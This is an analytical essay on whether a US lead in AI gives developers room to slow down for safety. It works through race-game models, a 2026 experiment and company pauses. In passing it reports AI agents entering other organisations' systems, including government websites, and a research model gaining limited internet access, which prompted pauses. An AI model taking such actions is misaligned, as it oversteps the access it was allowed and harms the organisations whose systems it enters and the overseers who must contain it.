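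The true loss could be smaller, because much of the research continued during the pauses, or larger, because some work stayed on hold for longer. Besides the largest planned training run, many other jobs involving Astra were still waiting on August 18 for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but did not say how many weeks the delays lasted.

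The US as a whole probably lost less than OpenAI did, because the national lead depends on whichever American company is furthest ahead, and Anthropic was advancing quickly in those months. A pause by one company shortens the US lead only if no other American company is at least as advanced.

Some safety measures slow research permanently. OpenAI now uses automated systems to monitor its models for signs of dangerous behaviour, and it estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. If all of its research needed such monitoring, 83% of its computing power would be left for the research. By the square-root rule that Parrack's estimates imply, research would then be about 9% slower, losing about a month of progress a year. That is slightly more than was lost to the two pauses in the calculation above, which attracted far more attention.

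### Could steady pacing cost nothing?

Parrack suggests that pacing might not slow the US down at all if it prevents setbacks like OpenAI's. He compares AI developers to long-distance runners, who may finish sooner if they don't sprint at the start.

Whether this works depends on how much slower the steady pace is. The two pauses took up 25 days, or about 7% of a year, so a company that could avoid them by working at 93% of full speed would make the same progress over the year. If all interruptions took up three months a year, it could avoid them by working at 75% of full speed and lose nothing. Stronger forms of pacing would slow a company much more. In Larsen and Dean's example, the American lab cuts its capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its computing power. By the square-root rule, it would then work at about 54% of its former speed and lose about five and a half months of progress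 a year. No developer is known to have lost nearly that much to accidents.

A slower pace would also have to prevent the interruptions, and it might not. OpenAI spent part of the summer strengthening its research systems, then had to stop again about a month after announcing the improvements. Parrack could fairly reply that OpenAI had resumed too soon. But OpenAI would have needed better isolation and monitoring at any speed, so a more cautious company would still have had to do part of the work OpenAI did during the pauses, only earlier.

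Slowing down earlier still has advantages, because a company that plans a slowdown can schedule other work for its chips and staff, whereas an emergency stop interrupts dozens of projects at once. So Parrack's claim is believable for a slowdown of perhaps 5 or 10%, but the extra year that Amodei wants would still use up some of the lead.

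## Whether a longer lead makes developers more careful

Even if the US lead is long enough to allow a delay, American companies may not choose one. The buffer view assumes that a country with time to spare will use some of it for safety. Researchers have examined that assumption with mathematical models of races and at least one experiment, and AI companies' decisions in 2026 offer some further evidence.

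### A race in which the leader spends its lead on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

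Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by going just below s − Δ, so it can expect a payoff of about s − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It has no reason to compete as long as s − Δ is no more than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e. The leader wants the highest safety level at which it still wins, so it chooses

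s = Δ / e

or complete safety if Δ is greater than e.

For example, suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up can win with a level of almost 0.5. Winning would give it a payoff of almost 0.5, and losing would give it 0.4, so it competes. If the leader chooses 0.6, the runner-up gets 0.3 whether it wins or loses, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety level to win.

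The model measures a lead by the precautions a rival would have to skip to catch up. To put this in months, suppose that skipping every precaution would save a developer ten months (an invented figure). The leader's safety level is then:

| Lead over the runner-up | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 20% |
| 3 months | 30% | 60% |
| 7 months | 70% | 100% |
| 12 months | 100% | 100% |

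These results support the buffer view, since a team with a bigger lead takes more precautions. But halving the enmity between teams improves safety as much as doubling the lead, and it doesn't require anyone to hold a rival back. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

In the model, however, the leader gains nothing by winning sooner or by a wider margin, so its only use for the lead is safety. A real company could spend the same months on more products or on getting further ahead.

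When capabilities are public, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it shrinks the leader's lead. If capabilities are spread evenly over a ten-month range, the average lead is 3.3 months with two teams and 1.7 months with five. At an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of a disaster from 67% to 83%.

Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can also raise the risk of a disaster. With two teams and the same settings, the chance of a disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's capability, and 67% if both teams know both. A team without this information takes precautions suited to an average rival, but a leader that knows its rival is just behind drops most of its precautions.

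### When the follower takes the risks

A longer lead could also make the follower more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology early or wait until they understand it better. The follower waits if the states are only moderately hostile or if it has little chance of winning. But if the states are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, it deploys early, and the risk to both states falls if it catches up.

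An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the follower values winning at 0, losing at −60 and a disaster at −100. If it waits, it will certainly lose, so waiting gives −60. If it deploys early, it has a 50% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 40% chance of losing. Deploying therefore gives an average of −10 − 24 = −34, so it takes the risk. If it values losing at only −10, waiting gives −10 and deploying gives −14, so it waits. It also waits if it values losing at −60 but has only a 5% chance of winning and the same 10% chance of causing a disaster, because deploying then gives −61.

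Chinese developers a few months behind seem closer to the first case than to the others. A US lead that grew from two months to seven could therefore make the American leader more careful and its Chinese rivals less careful. If the lead grew to several years, Chinese developers might see no point in taking risks, though Katzke and Futerman feared that such a lead could provoke an attack.

In the same model, extra time does not necessarily make AI less dangerous, because safety research can make a technology just safe enough for a state to deploy a version it would otherwise have left alone. The risk from that deployment can cancel out the improvement in safety.

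In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simple race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but each one raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

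The researchers had planned to test whether people played more safely when the maximum was 90% instead of 60%, and whether their attitudes to risk mattered. They found no significant effect of either. They looked at who was ahead only afterwards, and found weak statistical evidence that players who were behind made unsafe choices more often. In one of the two full analyses, players were significantly safer the further ahead they were (p = 0.048), but the effect was not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Both estimates are for pairs in which both players had just played safe. For a player who had just made an unsafe choice, being further ahead seemed to make another one slightly more likely.

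The other player's previous move was the most reliable predictor of a player's choice, and people tended to respond to an unsafe choice with one of their own. A game played for small stakes is a poor guide to how a company with billions of dollars invested would behave, but the result suggests that a leader's caution may depend at least as much on its rival's conduct as on the size of its lead.

### Slowing down if the rival will too

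Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a theoretical model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published 12 days after Amodei's September essay. They ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

At every moment, each of two firms chooses how fast to advance its AI, from standing still to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the best AI is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can happen that would end both firms' profits forever. The firms' choices depend on three numbers: α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows as its own AI improves, β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's AI improves, and g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed.

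If the risk of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, a slowdown is a stable outcome and racing regardless is not. Between the two limits, both outcomes are possible. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. The size of the leader's lead doesn't affect either limit, although it can affect when the leader stops.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with a risk of 0.9, in which a leader with the same small lead may slow down or race, depending on what it expects its rival to do. The leader is exactly level with safety knowledge. If it expects the rival to slow down after catching up, it slows down itself and lets the rival draw level. If it expects the rival to race whatever happens, it races too, because racing is worth 0.3448 and slowing down for a while is worth 0.3396.

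In this model, a leader that slows down gives up its whole lead, and in return both firms get a long period without risk. Amodei, by contrast, wants the US to slow down and stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a government that fears being overtaken would be much less willing than a company to trade its lead for a period without risk.

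They also find that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. If a firm's rival can't see a new model until its release, the firm can race in secret and build a lead before the rival responds. Delaying a release otherwise uses up very little of a lead, but each extra month of testing also keeps rivals from seeing what the company has for another month. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could help if they can tell others what they find.

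This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, in which information increases the danger. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their precautions once, so they can use information only to decide how much to cut them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, so they can also use information to catch a rival that breaks its word. AI companies make these decisions repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more relevant to them.

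### The nearest rival is usually American

In *Racing to the Precipice*, what matters is the lead over the closest rival. For an American company, that is usually another American company. In June 2026, the best model on sale, according to Artificial Analysis, was Anthropic's Opus 4.8, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a large gap to all the others, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #173*. (Anthropic's newer Fable 5 was substantially better, but it was off the market at the time.)

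Suppose the leader's closest American rival is one month behind, its closest Chinese rival is seven months behind, and both have an enmity of 1. Under the ten-month assumption, the Chinese rival would allow the leader a safety level of 70%, but the American rival allows only 10%. If export controls stretch the lead over China to 12 months, the safety level is still 10%. American companies probably mind each other's success less than Chinese companies mind it. But with a seven-month lead over China, the American rival's enmity would have to be below one-seventh for the Chinese rival to set the tighter limit.

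Competition between US developers is a serious problem for the buffer view. Much of the effort to lengthen the US lead goes into export controls, which don't give Anthropic or OpenAI any more time before the other catches up.

Other models also find that competition between companies tends to reduce safety. According to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, when the same total resources are divided among more firms, resources shift from safety to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even when they expect to end up worse off if they succeed. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, finds that companies are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are similar, though competition can also make a company wait to learn from its rivals' experience. American frontier companies use very similar methods, so they seem more likely to deploy too early than to wait.

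*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how competition affects the speed and risk of moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field. Three competing labs would take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule limited all three to the pace that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. If only one lab adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow down only partly, and most of the benefit would be lost.

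These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce the racing speed he had assumed. The low figure of 4.1% depends on safety knowledge building up steadily, so that each year of normal safety work cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If safety research is harder than that, a slower pace reduces the danger much less.

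In the model, labs also slow down to the joint pace if they all publish their discoveries immediately, because then none of them can gain a lead. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late, keep some research private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

### Binding domestic rivals with one law

Amodei's answer to domestic competition is that American companies, unlike countries, can all be bound by one law. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that dealing with AI's risks would require some government actions "that bind everyone", though he also warned that regulation often backfires. His September plan relied on government support for some of its common limits, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

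In the ten-month example, if a law held every American company to the same precautions, the American rival would no longer constrain the leader. The leader could raise its safety level from 10% to 70%, and each extra month of lead over China would then add ten percentage points. Export controls therefore work much better with domestic rules than alone. A longer lead over China might also make Congress more willing to pass such a law, since opponents of these laws often point to China, but Trump has used the existing lead as a reason not to slow down.

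A common rule wouldn't lengthen the US lead over China, though. The slower pace in Gan's model adds 51 months, and the US is about seven months ahead. Unless Chinese developers also slowed down, the US could delay for only a small part of that time before losing its lead.

Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This works best for the company in front, which gives Anthropic a safety reason to stay ahead, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own account of recruitment. The effect is plausible for practices that are fairly easy to copy, such as publishing a risk report, but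 a rival has much more to lose by copying a two-month delay.

### What companies held back in 2026

AI companies withheld models or paused training at least four times between April and October 2026:

| When | What the company did | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners | the model's hacking ability |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | the Hugging Face incident, and signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks |
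| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | a research model had gained limited internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | the model's behaviour did not meet its safety standard |

Neither company gave its lead as the reason. Anthropic based its decision on what a finished model could do, and OpenAI based its decisions on incidents, dangerous abilities and a model's behaviour. By the time of the cancelled release, OpenAI was dealing with a series of incidents. Its agents had got into other organisations' systems, including government websites, and it has since notified more than 100 organisations of such activity, according to Parrack.

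Anthropic's lead mattered to the Mythos Preview decision, even though it wasn't the stated reason. Anthropic restricted the model so that defenders could fix their software before attackers had a similar one, and this could work only while nobody else had such a model. CAISI's tests showed that Anthropic was clearly ahead in the skill that made the model dangerous, and it held the model back. The buffer view predicts this, but a company that is ahead in a dangerous skill also has more to be careful about, and one case can't separate the two explanations.

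OpenAI's pauses are harder to attribute to a lead. The company had no comfortable margin over Anthropic, and Kimi K3 had seemed to close much of the gap with China a month before the first pause. OpenAI still paused twice, which suggests that a close race doesn't always make companies careless. But the incidents had put it under so much pressure that it might have paused regardless of its lead.

In one decision that year, Anthropic did cite its competitors as a reason to weaken its commitment to delay. In February, it dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. In June, after a dispute over a jailbreak, the White House took Anthropic's Fable 5 and a related model off the market for at least a week. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei had tried to explain to officials why he saw no need to shut the model down.

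A lead of a few months did not prevent delays of several weeks, which counts against the claim that a narrow lead leaves no room for delay. It is much harder to tell whether a longer lead would have produced longer delays, because the capabilities of Chinese models stayed roughly six to eight months behind for most of the year, and there is no period with a two-year lead for comparison. The public record is also one-sided. Companies announce their pauses, but a company that skipped a month of testing because a rival was about to release a model would have good reason not to disclose it.

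### Limits for the whole industry

September's calls to slow down also had little to do with being ahead. Amodei cited the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face incident, and he mentioned the US lead as something that coordinated pacing would preserve. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They also note that critics worry government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front.

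The first common commitment came on September 29, when the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan reports that it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. In his model, if every lab raised the share of its compute that goes to safety research from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% at the slower common pace. The exact numbers depend on his assumptions, but audits alone don't change what a company gains by being first.

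By November, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei pointed out that the accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. He still thought a law was necessary, and the one he outlined included speed limits.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the whole industry limit AI development and use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the common yardstick (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, took up the idea. They want labs to agree on how smart superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

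OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". It also recognises that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems, but it doesn't present the limits as a way to use an American lead.

A shared limit on capability would still use up the leader's lead, because developers behind it can keep going until they reach the limit too. Suppose the leader reaches the limit in January and needs six months to build the required safeguards. An American rival two months behind catches up in March. A Chinese developer that starts seven months behind and keeps its pace is one month behind by July, and if it hasn't joined the agreement, it doesn't have to stop at the limit. For the American companies, this is close to the slowdown in Fudenberg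 and Koh's model, where the leader waits for safety knowledge and lets its rival catch up. If China stays outside the agreement, the US will fall behind if the limit holds American companies back for longer than the US lead.

How capability is measured also matters, because reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. A company might therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models keep getting stronger. Its rivals would then have the same reason to distrust it as if it were hiding its models.
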